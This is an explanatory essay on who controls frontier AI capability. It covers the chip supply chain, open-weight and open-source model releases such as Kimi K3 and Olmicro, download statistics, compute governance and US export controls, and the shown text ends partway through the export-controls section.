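# Who controls frontier AI capability: open-source communities, chip suppliers or a few large developers

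## What frontier AI is made from and what it means to control it

Frontier AI models are the most capable artificial intelligence systems at a given time. Most are large language models, programs that take in text (and often images) and produce text, computer code or a series of actions on a computer. Frontier capability is what the best of these models can do, and it improves so quickly that a leading model can look ordinary a year later.

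Building a frontier AI model takes specialised chips, a lot of electricity, research skill and money. A handful of firms make the chips, and a handful of others own most of the data centres that house them. Some developers keep the finished model on servers they control and sell access to it. Others publish the model as a file, which anyone with enough hardware can then run and the developer cannot take back. People disagree about who controls the technology largely because the inputs are scarce but the published models are free to copy.

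### From the lithography machine to the download

Frontier companies publish little about how they train their models, so the whole process is easier to follow in a small model. Olmicro 2.7B is a language model that Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released on 30 November 2026. It is far from the frontier, but it runs on the same kind of hardware as frontier models, and Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* lists the chips used, the training time and the amount of data.

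The Dutch company ASML builds extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. It is the only company that makes them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. Chipmakers buy the machines, above all TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC makes chips designed by other firms, including Google, Amazon, AMD and Nvidia, which designed the B300 chips that trained Olmicro. Huawei relies on a separate chain of manufacturers because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC.

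Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* distinguishes an AI chip's logic, which does the arithmetic, from its high-bandwidth memory, which stores data and feeds it to the logic at high speed. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of this memory and ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and logic into one unit in a step called advanced packaging. Chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps.

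The chips then go into a data centre. Ai2 trained Olmicro 2.7B for about a week on 128 B300s, housed in 16 servers of eight chips each. A frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, each drawing about as much power as a microwave oven. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion, use enough electricity for the population of Seattle and have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

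The firm that trains a model often does not own the chips it uses. Most of the world's AI chips belong to the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents most of its computing power, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind presumably uses mostly chips that its parent company owns.

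People in the field call this processing power compute, whether it is used to train models, run experiments or serve users. They measure the size of a training run by its total number of FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. They measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

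### Training, running, fine-tuning and distillation

Training is the process that turns data and compute into a model. A language model starts as a large set of arbitrary numbers. The training program has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, measures the error, and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the next prediction will be better. For Olmicro 2.7B, Ai2 did this over 5.27 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per number per token, which gives

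6 × 2.7 billion × 5.27 trillion ≈ 8.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The numbers that come out at the end are the model's weights, which hold nearly everything it has learned and are stored as a file. Kimi K3, a much larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes. That fits on an ordinary hard drive, though no ordinary computer can run the model at a useful speed.

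Running a model, or inference, means using its weights to compute an output from an input, one token at a time, without changing the weights. Many large models reduce the computation needed by using only some of their weights for each token. Kimi K3, for example, activates 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks, or "experts", at a time. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but a service with millions of users still needs many chips.

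Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own records to make it write better clinical summaries. Fine-tuning needs far less compute than training from scratch, and it can also weaken or remove the refusal behavior that the original developer trained into the model.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This requires access to the stronger model's answers but not its weights, so other developers can learn from a model even if its owner never publishes it. How much ability distillation transfers is disputed.

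A developer can release a trained model in two main ways. It can host the model, so that users send requests over the internet to servers that the developer or a partner runs. Or it can post the weights for download, as Ai2 did with Olmicro on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Many developers do both. Epoch AI notes that the large clouds rent out access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as to models whose weights are public.

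### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A closed model is one that users can reach only through its developer's or a partner's servers, or cannot reach at all because the developer has not released it. With Claude, for example, Anthropic can see what customers ask, refuse requests, close accounts, change the price and retire old versions.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes its data and code. A current example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), Moonshot first offered the model through its own applications, then posted the weights in early November 2026. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), users of an open-weight model can run it locally for the price of hardware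 and electricity, or pick any company willing to host it, and can fine-tune it on private data without giving that data to a developer.

"Open source" is a stricter standard than "open weight", though the press and many companies use the terms interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has published a definition for AI based on four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. The definition requires a developer to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they have no right to share, but they must still describe it completely, including where it came from and how they selected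 and filtered it.

A current example is Olmicro, a family of five models that Ai2 released with the training data, the code and 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. This openness matters most to people who want to know why a model behaves as it does. Researchers working with Olmo, an earlier and larger Ai2 family, added new facts to the training data and watched the model memorise some and forget others, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

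Few well-known open models meet that definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe it requires. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day") announced the release of Kimi K3's weights, a technical report on the training methods and three pieces of the software used in training, but no training data. K3 is therefore more open than a model released only as weights, but it is still not open source under the definition.

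### Three powers that "control" can mean

Control over AI can mean the power to build frontier models, the power to deny others the means of building them, or the power to set the terms on which people use them. Much of the argument over who controls AI arises because the word "control" covers all three.

Building a frontier model takes compute, data, and people who can run a very large training job efficiently. A supplier or its government can deny others access if the supplier is at a bottleneck, a stage of supply with very few suppliers. ASML could not train a frontier model, but a decision about where it may ship its machines affects who else can. The terms of use cover who may use a model, for what, at what price and with which safeguards. A company that hosts its model can enforce its terms on every request, but one that has published its weights must rely on a licence and the courts.

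Kimi K3 shows how far these powers can be separated. Moonshot built the model and published its weights, but kept everything it needed to build the next one, including its staff, data and methods. K3.1 Pro followed within months. Moonshot therefore holds the power to build, at least at a level near the frontier.

Most of its power over the terms went out with the file. From 16 July 2026 Moonshot offered K3 only on its own platform. By 27 July the weights were public, and from then on, as Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* observed, anyone with the considerable hardware required could run the model without dealing with its maker. The licence on the download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, lets anyone copy, modify, fine-tune and sell the model, and puts two conditions on large businesses:

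- A company that sells access to language models, and whose revenue together with its affiliates exceeds $20 million over any twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.
- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

Neither condition applies to a firm that uses the model only internally. Willison pointed out that the licence for Kimi K2, a year earlier, had only the naming rule, so Moonshot has been taking back some of this power. Interconnected called the new condition's $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already passes it. Analysts cited in Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* expected few customers to run such a large model on their own machines,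 which leaves the clouds as the main route to business users. Moonshot therefore keeps some control over the companies that resell K3, but almost none over a laboratory, government agency or criminal group that downloads the file and runs it on its own chips.

Moonshot makes no chips, so the power to deny them to a rival lies with others. Moonshot says the compute it used to train K3 was far from ample, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

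Anthropic, a closed developer, builds Claude and sets the terms on which people use it. But it rents most of its compute, so its ability to build Claude depends on contracts with Amazon and Google, which also develop their own AI models.

### Four positions

Four answers to the question of who controls frontier capability recur in the debate.

- **Open communities.** The researchers, companies and volunteers who publish methods and weights spread capability so fast that nobody can keep it to themselves for long.
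- **Chip suppliers.** Whoever holds the scarce stages of chip production decides who can train a frontier model at all.
- **Large developers and clouds.** A few companies with the money, the staff and the data centres decide what gets built and how everyone else may use it.
- **Governments.** States have the final say, because they can restrict chip sales, block or delay a model's release, and bind every company within their borders by law.

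People who hold these positions are often answering different questions. Those who say that open communities have won usually mean the power over terms, because nobody can recall weights that have been released, while those who say that chips decide everything usually mean the power to deny. Both can be right about the same model. A tighter export rule might slow the training of Moonshot's next model, but it would not affect the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

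The biggest disagreement that remains once the terms are clear is about the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. If the lag is a few months, a closed developer can set the terms for any given ability for only that long, since users who dislike the terms can wait for an open-weight model. If it is several years, the leading companies can decide for a long time who gets to use their most powerful systems. The case for chip suppliers similarly depends on compute being hard to replace. Their control would be weaker if a developer could reach the frontier with a fraction of the chips, through distillation or more efficient training.

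## The case that open communities drive progress

People who believe that open communities control frontier capability argue first that a finished model spreads easily. Once a developer has published its methods, software tools and weights, they say, thousands of people will improve them and pass them on, and neither the developer nor a government can get them back.

The researcher Nathan Lambert, who worked on Ai2's Olmo models and now writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued in *6 months to live for open models* (2026) that "there is no stopping the open-source ecosystem". If the United States banned a model that China still allowed, he wrote, law-abiding American companies would lose access to it while criminals could easily go on using it. He thought only a global agreement could limit open models, and he saw none coming. He added that the rising cost of training had not yet reduced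 the number of groups able to build strong models.

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* makes the argument in terms of national strategy. For most of a decade, the United States has tried to keep its lead by controlling scarce technologies, above all advanced chips. Open-weight models are much harder to police than shipments of equipment because they spread through downloads, adaptations and networks of developers on every continent. The essay accepts that export controls impose real costs and buy time. But it argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI, because most governments, universities and start-ups will never train a frontier model and will build on whichever open one suits them.

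Much of the American technology industry made a related case on 24 July 2026 in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first version had 25 signers, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The signers compared open weights to the open-source software that underlies most of the internet, and argued that open models lower costs, keep customers from depending on one supplier and let outsiders find flaws. They accepted that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They asked the government for shared datasets and testing tools, more compute for start-ups and researchers, and no "premature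 restrictions".

Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reported that the letter came amid speculation about new federal limits. A ban could do a lot of damage to American companies that host or fine-tune open models, even though nobody could stop the files from circulating elsewhere. Many of the signers have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers for them. None of the signers promised in the letter to release a model.

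"Progress" in this argument mostly means the spread of AI capability, which may slow the development of frontier models. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and supports open models, has called them "decelerationist", and Lambert agrees with him on the economics. Strong open models push down closed developers' prices, leaving them less profit to spend on the next model and making investors more cautious. Lambert thinks the tradeoff is worthwhile because cheaper models reach more businesses and fewer people depend on a couple of companies.

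### How a released model spreads

The process starts when a developer posts a model's weights, usually on Hugging Face and often with a technical report on how it trained them. Other people can then use the weights, the methods or both.

Few people can run a large model at its original size, so somebody usually compresses it. The most common technique, quantisation, rounds each weight so that it takes up fewer bits. A model with 27 billion weights needs 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. The rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate. One of the busiest suppliers of these versions is Unsloth, a community account that posts compressed and ready-to-tune copies of other developers' models. According to an August 2026 Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, Unsloth ranks third on Hugging Face as a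 source of models that other people have built on, behind Alibaba's Qwen and Google.

Fine-tuning has become cheap too, largely because of a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small addition to them. If a layer of the model contains a table of weights W, the adapted layer uses

W + B × A

where B is a tall, narrow table and A a short, wide one. Suppose W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million weights. With a "rank" of 32, B and A together have 2 × 5,000 × 32 = 320,000 numbers, a little over 1% as many. Raschka (2026), in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, describes a recent case, BTL-3, a rank-32 addition that adapts a 27-billion-weight Qwen model for writing code and using software tools. Cisco took a more thorough approach with a much smaller model. It started from IBM's Granite 4.0 1B and trained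 it further, first on worked examples and then by trial and error, to do cybersecurity tasks at a command line.

Models like these are derivatives, and anyone can build on them in turn. A derivative can also combine the work of rival companies. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from Alibaba on answers from its own much larger R1. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use open language models, puts downloads of the resulting model at 24.7 million by May 2026.

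Developers can adopt each other's published methods without sharing model weights. In late 2024 researchers published Gated Delta Networks, a design that lets a model keep a running summary of a long text instead of comparing every token with every earlier one. Moonshot AI developed and published a version called Kimi Delta Attention, then used it in Kimi K3. Lambert traces related designs in Ai2's Olmo Hybrid and Alibaba's latest Qwen models, and Raschka found Moonshot's version in Solar Open 2, from the South Korean company Upstage. Academics did much to develop the idea, and it reached models near the frontier in less than two years.

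This kind of sharing favours open developers less than it might seem to. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the companies with the most compute read the same papers and can copy an open competitor more easily than it can copy them. A published method helps everyone, but a closed developer does not have to publish what it adds.

### The release of Kimi K3

For its first eleven days, Kimi K3 was in practice a closed model, and developers paid Moonshot AI $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens to use it. In *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence*, its announcement of 16 July 2026, Moonshot promised to release the full weights by 27 July and admitted that K3 still trailed the best closed models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot attracted so many customers that it ran short of computing capacity and had to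 stop taking new subscriptions.

The weights appeared on the promised day. Moonshot had done the compression itself, training the model to work with most of its weights rounded to 4 bits so that users would lose little accuracy. This explains the size of the download:

2.8 trillion weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 terabytes,

which is close to the actual 1.56. According to the model card, the description that Moonshot AI published with the file, K3 uses 104 billion of its weights for each token. Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more linked AI chips, so the people who can download K3 far outnumber those who can run it.

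Moonshot released three training tools with K3's weights: MoonEP, FlashKDA and AgentEnv (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The code it contributed to vLLM, a free program for serving models, was more immediately useful to hosts. It lets vLLM reuse earlier computation when K3 reads the same text again. In his post of 27 July, Willison counted seven companies offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own prices.

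Those matching prices are unusual for an open-weight model, since hosts normally try to undercut one another. The licence may be part of the reason, because it requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, which lets Moonshot ask for a share of the revenue. The licence, which Moonshot AI posted with the weights, covers companies that let customers control the model's inputs, settings or training data. It exempts companies that build K3 into a specific feature of their own product and those that only pass requests along to another host. Businesses that use K3 through Moonshot or one of its certified partners also avoid both of the licence's special conditions.

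Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and according to Interconnected it attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later models. With K3, Moonshot tried to keep the publicity that open weights bring while still being paid by companies that resell the model. The separate agreements with these companies also make them easier for governments to regulate than companies that have only downloaded the weights.

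### How widely people use open models

OpenRouter, which lets developers reach hundreds of models through one account, publishes how much text each model processes. In the week K3 was announced, the top five models by tokens processed were all Chinese open-weight models, from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Price explains much of their popularity. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that a cheaper model is good enough for many routine jobs and can cost up to 50 times less.

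OpenRouter's customers are unrepresentative, though. Epoch AI calls OpenRouter's rankings "kinda misleading" because most people who use Claude probably reach it some other way. The rankings also change quickly. Lambert and Brand found that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27.2% of open-model tokens by January 2026, while Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Those shares cover only each month's ten most-used open models, so Meta's zero means that none of its models were in the top ten. A developer can switch models on OpenRouter by changing a line of code, so a high rank there is weak evidence of lasting influence.

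At the end of 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for as much as 60% of downloads from Hugging Face, according to The Decoder. Among models downloaded in 2025 within a year of their creation, Chinese models had 44.2% of downloads and American models 27.9%. In August 2026 Alibaba announced that its models had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months. Hugging Face counted 2.05 billion Qwen downloads for the year so far, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Alibaba also distributes Qwen elsewhere, including on its own site ModelScope, which might explain part of the difference. Even the lower figure is far above Hugging Face's counts for Google (418 million) and Meta (227 million), which Fortune (2026) reported.

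Downloads are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model file, including repeated requests for the same small model from automated tests, while a cloud company may download a model once and then serve it to millions of people. The totals also mostly reflect small models, with those under 10 billion weights accounting for about three-quarters of downloads in the data that Lambert and Brand collected. Six small Qwen models had about as many downloads in February 2026 as all models from Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Much of Qwen's lead therefore comes from models that are far from the frontier. Among models with more than 250 billion weights, DeepSeek led with 47% of downloads.

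Counting derivatives comes closer to measuring influence, because somebody has chosen to build on the original. In the August report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models based on Qwen, 82,506 based on Google's models and, by its ratios, about 58,000 based on Meta's. People were adding roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. But according to baeke.info's (2026) summary of the same report, 85.6% of models on the site have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of models account for 99.2% of all downloads. The derivative count also leaves out models that companies fine-tune for their own use and never post.

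Hugging Face (2026) found that developers with no company or institution behind them accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, while industry's share fell from around 70% to 37%. These individuals and small groups mostly compress, adapt and redistribute models and rarely train large ones from scratch, but they have a large influence on what ordinary users can run.

### The few companies that train the models

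In a 2024 article in *Nature*, David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that openness on its own does little to reduce the power of large companies. They granted that an open model can be easier to inspect, reuse and extend, but said that a few companies still controlled the compute, data and labour needed to make one. Two of these companies, Meta and Google, had also created the main software for building AI. The article's examples predate the rise of the Chinese developers, so its list of companies is out of date.

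The division of labour they described has lasted better. When Lambert and Brand listed the ten most downloaded models with more than 250 billion weights in May 2026, all ten came from five companies: DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. Some of these companies are short of compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. A volunteer group that adapts these companies' models has far less compute than they do.

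If the people who adapt models depend on a few companies, those companies can hurt them by no longer releasing new models. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that users come to depend more on the next release than on the weights they have already downloaded. Those weights keep working, but they soon fall behind. Switching to another family of models is still easy, but Sharma expects it to become harder as a country's engineers, tools and fine-tuned models build up around one supplier.

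Meta has shown how quickly a supplier can change its mind, and developers who had built on its Llama models had no say in its decisions. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Meta was reported to be discussing whether to abandon the open release of its largest Llama 4 model and planning to keep its next generation closed. Meta then said it would "eventually" offer open versions. In July Lambert listed its Muse Spark 1.1 among the leading models without open weights, but by late August Fortune named Meta as one of the most notable recent American challengers in open models.

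Alibaba has been open and closed at the same time. It publishes Qwen models in many sizes, but has historically kept the largest ones for customers of its cloud. Sharma describes the free models as a way of drawing people into that cloud, whose AI revenue helps to justify about $17 billion a year of new infrastructure. Other companies have their own reasons to publish:

- **Moonshot** needed attention and customers outside China. Its annual recurring revenue passed $100 million about a month after it released the open model Kimi K2.5, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026), and Sharma cites reports that income from its paid service has tripled since K3.
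- **Nvidia** sells chips, and gains when more people have models to run on them.
- **Meta and Microsoft** can profit from what economists call commoditising a complement. If models become cheap, people will spend more on the products that go with them, such as cloud services or social media.

These motives are real, but each lasts only while openness earns a company more money than it loses. Lambert, in *Interconnects*, concedes that very few businesses have a real financial reason to build open models, and that most do it out of hope, principle or generosity.

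### What happens when a leader closes

Supporters of open communities reply that the supply of open models doesn't depend on any single company. A company with plenty of customers can keep its best model to itself, but a rival with few customers gains by giving one away. So whenever a leading supplier stops releasing open models, another has a reason to take its place.

The record since 2023 mostly fits this argument. Lambert and Brand describe three periods, in each of which one region accounted for more than half of downloads. The French company Mistral led first, then Meta with Llama 3, then Chinese developers after DeepSeek and Qwen released their models. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, had an especially strong effect on other companies. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek when it published the weights of ERNIE 4.5. Some Chinese companies began training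 general models only after seeing DeepSeek's success, and Lambert, quoted by Willison, says many of them roughly matched the best open models in just six months. Similarly, within days of K3's announcement, Alibaba said it would publish the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter model Qwen 3.8, after years of keeping its largest models closed.

If companies publish weights because they are behind and want attention, their open models will tend to stay somewhat behind, and a company that catches up will have less reason to keep publishing. Lambert thinks the core strategy of most Chinese laboratories is closer to that of Anthropic or OpenAI than outsiders suppose. In his view, they want to build the best model they can, and openness was the practical way to find users. Moonshot's stricter licence for K3 is an early sign that companies may become less open once they have users. However, Moonshot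 has not closed its models, and it released the weights of K3.1 Pro in November.

Competition also offers less protection when the competitors are under the same government. Most developers now publishing models near the frontier are Chinese, and Sharma cites reports that the Chinese government has considered controlling the export of their most advanced weights. Open communities would be in a stronger position if they could get models from developers in several countries.

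### American and fully open suppliers

American companies still supply many open models, though few are as large or capable as the leading Chinese ones. Google has the Gemma family, and OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in 2025. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, about six times as many as any other model in its size class. Nvidia's Nemotron models had 30.7 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, and IBM's Granite models had 8.6 million. Lambert and Brand put the newer and smaller American suppliers, which include Nvidia and IBM but not OpenAI, at roughly 56 million downloads in total, compared with 942 million for Qwen over its lifetime.

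Several start-ups have joined them. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026. Lambert considers it strong but not in the same class as K3. Poolside released its flagship Laguna-M.1 under a standard free licence and has gone further than most, announcing that "Open weights are now our default", as Interconnects reported. Reflection AI argued for exemptions for open models at a June meeting on the government's testing programme, but had not yet launched a public model when Lambert wrote about it in July.

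Ai2's Olmo family had 14.8 million downloads, compared with Nvidia's 30.7 million over the same period, but unlike the other American models, it partly addresses the objection about dependence. If every company stopped publishing weights, people could keep adapting the models they had, but they could not learn how to train a successor from the weights alone. Ai2 also publishes its data and code, so another group could repeat the whole process and improve on it, although it would still need the chips.

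## The case that chip suppliers hold the bottleneck

People who think chip suppliers control frontier AI argue that hardware is the ingredient somebody can still withhold when everything else is on the internet. Ai2, for example, can give away its data and code, but not the chips it trains on. A file can reach a million people at almost no cost, while a chip comes from one of a few factories, does one customer's work at a time and stays where its owner puts it.

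Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made this case at length. The paper's 19 authors, who came from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, argued that compute is a better handle on AI than data or algorithms because of four properties:

- **Detectability.** Large-scale training takes thousands of chips in big data centres that use a lot of power, so outsiders can find them.
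- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it.
- **Quantifiability.** Officials can count chips and look up how fast each one is.
- **Supply chain concentration.** A few companies dominate several key steps in making AI chips, and they cannot expand quickly.

They rated the other ingredients of AI, and finished models, in the same way:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
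|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The "medium" excludability of a trained model is an average of closed models like Claude and downloadable ones like Kimi K3.

This matters largely because developers need many chips. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023. The computing a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers got most of the growth by buying more chips.

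Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that better algorithms and cheaper chips keep reducing the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability, such as GPT-4's, even as the compute needed to reach the frontier rises. Withholding chips can therefore influence who leads, but it can only delay everyone else in reaching the level the leaders have today.

### Finding, withholding and counting chips

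Large clusters are hard to hide. One with 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, networking and storage, and its owner needs permits and a very large grid connection. Outsiders can learn a lot about such sites. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

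But in early 2026, the large data centres that Epoch AI had located held only a minority of the world's estimated AI compute. Locating a data centre also does not reveal what its chips are doing. Most data centres run other work alongside AI, and Sastry and colleagues pointed out that a regulator would need the owner's records to tell the two apart.

Whoever has a chip can easily keep others from using it, but that is usually not the company that made it. Nvidia can refuse to sell to a buyer, but once it sells chips to a cloud company, that company decides who may rent them. A Chinese developer that cannot buy the chips may be able to rent them in Malaysia. It is also much harder to keep people from running models than from training them, because running a single copy takes far fewer chips. Chips are still easier to withhold than ideas such as the encryption algorithm RSA, which the US government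 tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

Nobody outside the industry has a full count of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales from the company's revenue and chip prices, then checks the result against Nvidia's own statements. Nvidia has disclosed shipping 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China and cannot identify the owners of a significant minority of the world's AI compute.

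H100-equivalents are also a flawed unit because they compare peak arithmetic, which matters most in training. Serving a model also depends on how fast data moves from memory to the chip and between chips. When Epoch AI accounted for this, it found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. A limit based on arithmetic alone would have missed much of that increase.

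### The supply chain, stage by stage

The chain starts with ASML, the only company that sells EUV lithography machines. The machines make their light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and they steer the light with mirrors because glass would absorb it. Engineers spent decades and billions of dollars getting this to work, and a competitor would have to do the same before it had a product to sell. Some analysts think chipmakers could produce high-end chips without EUV, but much less efficiently.

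TSMC had about 90% of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips in 2020, according to Sastry and colleagues, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC still makes nearly all leading AI chips. Samsung can buy the same machines from ASML, but matching TSMC's yield is much harder. Yield is the share of chips that come out working, and a manufacturer improves it mainly by making large numbers of chips for paying customers. Switching manufacturers is risky for those customers because they have to adapt each design to the new factory's process.

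SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory by stacking thin memory chips on top of one another and running connections vertically through the stack, so one bad layer can ruin all the others. Suppose a stack has 12 layers. If 99% of layers come out right, then

0.99¹² ≈ 89%

of the stacks work. If 95% of layers come out right, only 54% of them do. A newcomer whose process is slightly worse at each layer therefore wastes far more of its output. It also has to persuade chip designers to test its memory and build it into products that they plan years ahead.

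TSMC's advanced packaging process, CoWoS, mounts memory and logic chips side by side on a base with very fine wiring. It needs its own equipment and factory space, so TSMC can have enough logic chips and still lack the capacity to package them.

Designers can enter the market most easily because they do not need a factory, but they need several years, a large engineering team and software that lets developers use the chip without rewriting their programs. Nvidia has a long head start here because researchers began training neural networks on its graphics chips well over a decade ago. Google and Amazon could afford to catch up partly because they are their own first customers. AMD sells its chips to other companies, including Oracle, which planned to start with 50,000 MI450 chips in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI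 Silicon Strategies*.

Epoch AI reported that demand for finished chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, but it is harder to say which production step is limiting output. In January 2026, the US government required exporters of some AI chips to China to certify that the orders would not take foundry capacity away from American customers. This suggests officials thought TSMC's production lines were scarce, but it doesn't show that they were, and memory or packaging may have been just as tight.

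Although new suppliers take a long time to enter the chain, the existing ones have increased supply faster than the word "bottleneck" suggests. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Part of that growth comes from better designs, which get more computing out of each chip.

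### Commercial power and the power to refuse a sale

Scarcity gives chip suppliers the commercial power to raise prices, choose whose orders to fill first and help favoured customers pay. Even companies with budgets of several billion dollars have had to wait months or years for large orders, according to Sastry and colleagues, so getting chips earlier is worth a lot to them.

Broadcom, an American company, helps Google and OpenAI turn their designs into finished chips. It has also joined the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone in a plan to provide more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The first $35 billion, which closed in June 2026, was for a one-gigawatt Anthropic project. At that rate, the whole plan would cost about $700 billion. A chip supplier that helps arrange that much money has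 some say in which developers can grow.

However, a supplier has little reason to use this power to shut out a paying customer. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues saw no sign that compute providers were using their position for political ends, though they thought that might change.

Suppliers turn business away because governments make them. Nvidia designed the H800 and H20, and AMD the MI308X, to fit within American limits on sales to China. Both companies already had faster chips and would presumably have preferred to sell those. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States can also restrict chips made abroad if the manufacturer used American technology. It can therefore keep TSMC, in Taiwan, from making advanced AI chips for Huawei.

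The power to deny chips therefore depends on both the suppliers and the government. A US ban can restrict supply because the suppliers' near-monopolies leave buyers with few alternatives, but the suppliers would mostly go on selling if the government didn't order them to stop.

### US export controls since 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes export rules, introduced the main controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced AI chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment, as well as other goods for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them. From 17 November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. In December 2024, the bureau added high-bandwidth memory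 and more chipmaking equipment to make it harder for China to produce advanced chips.

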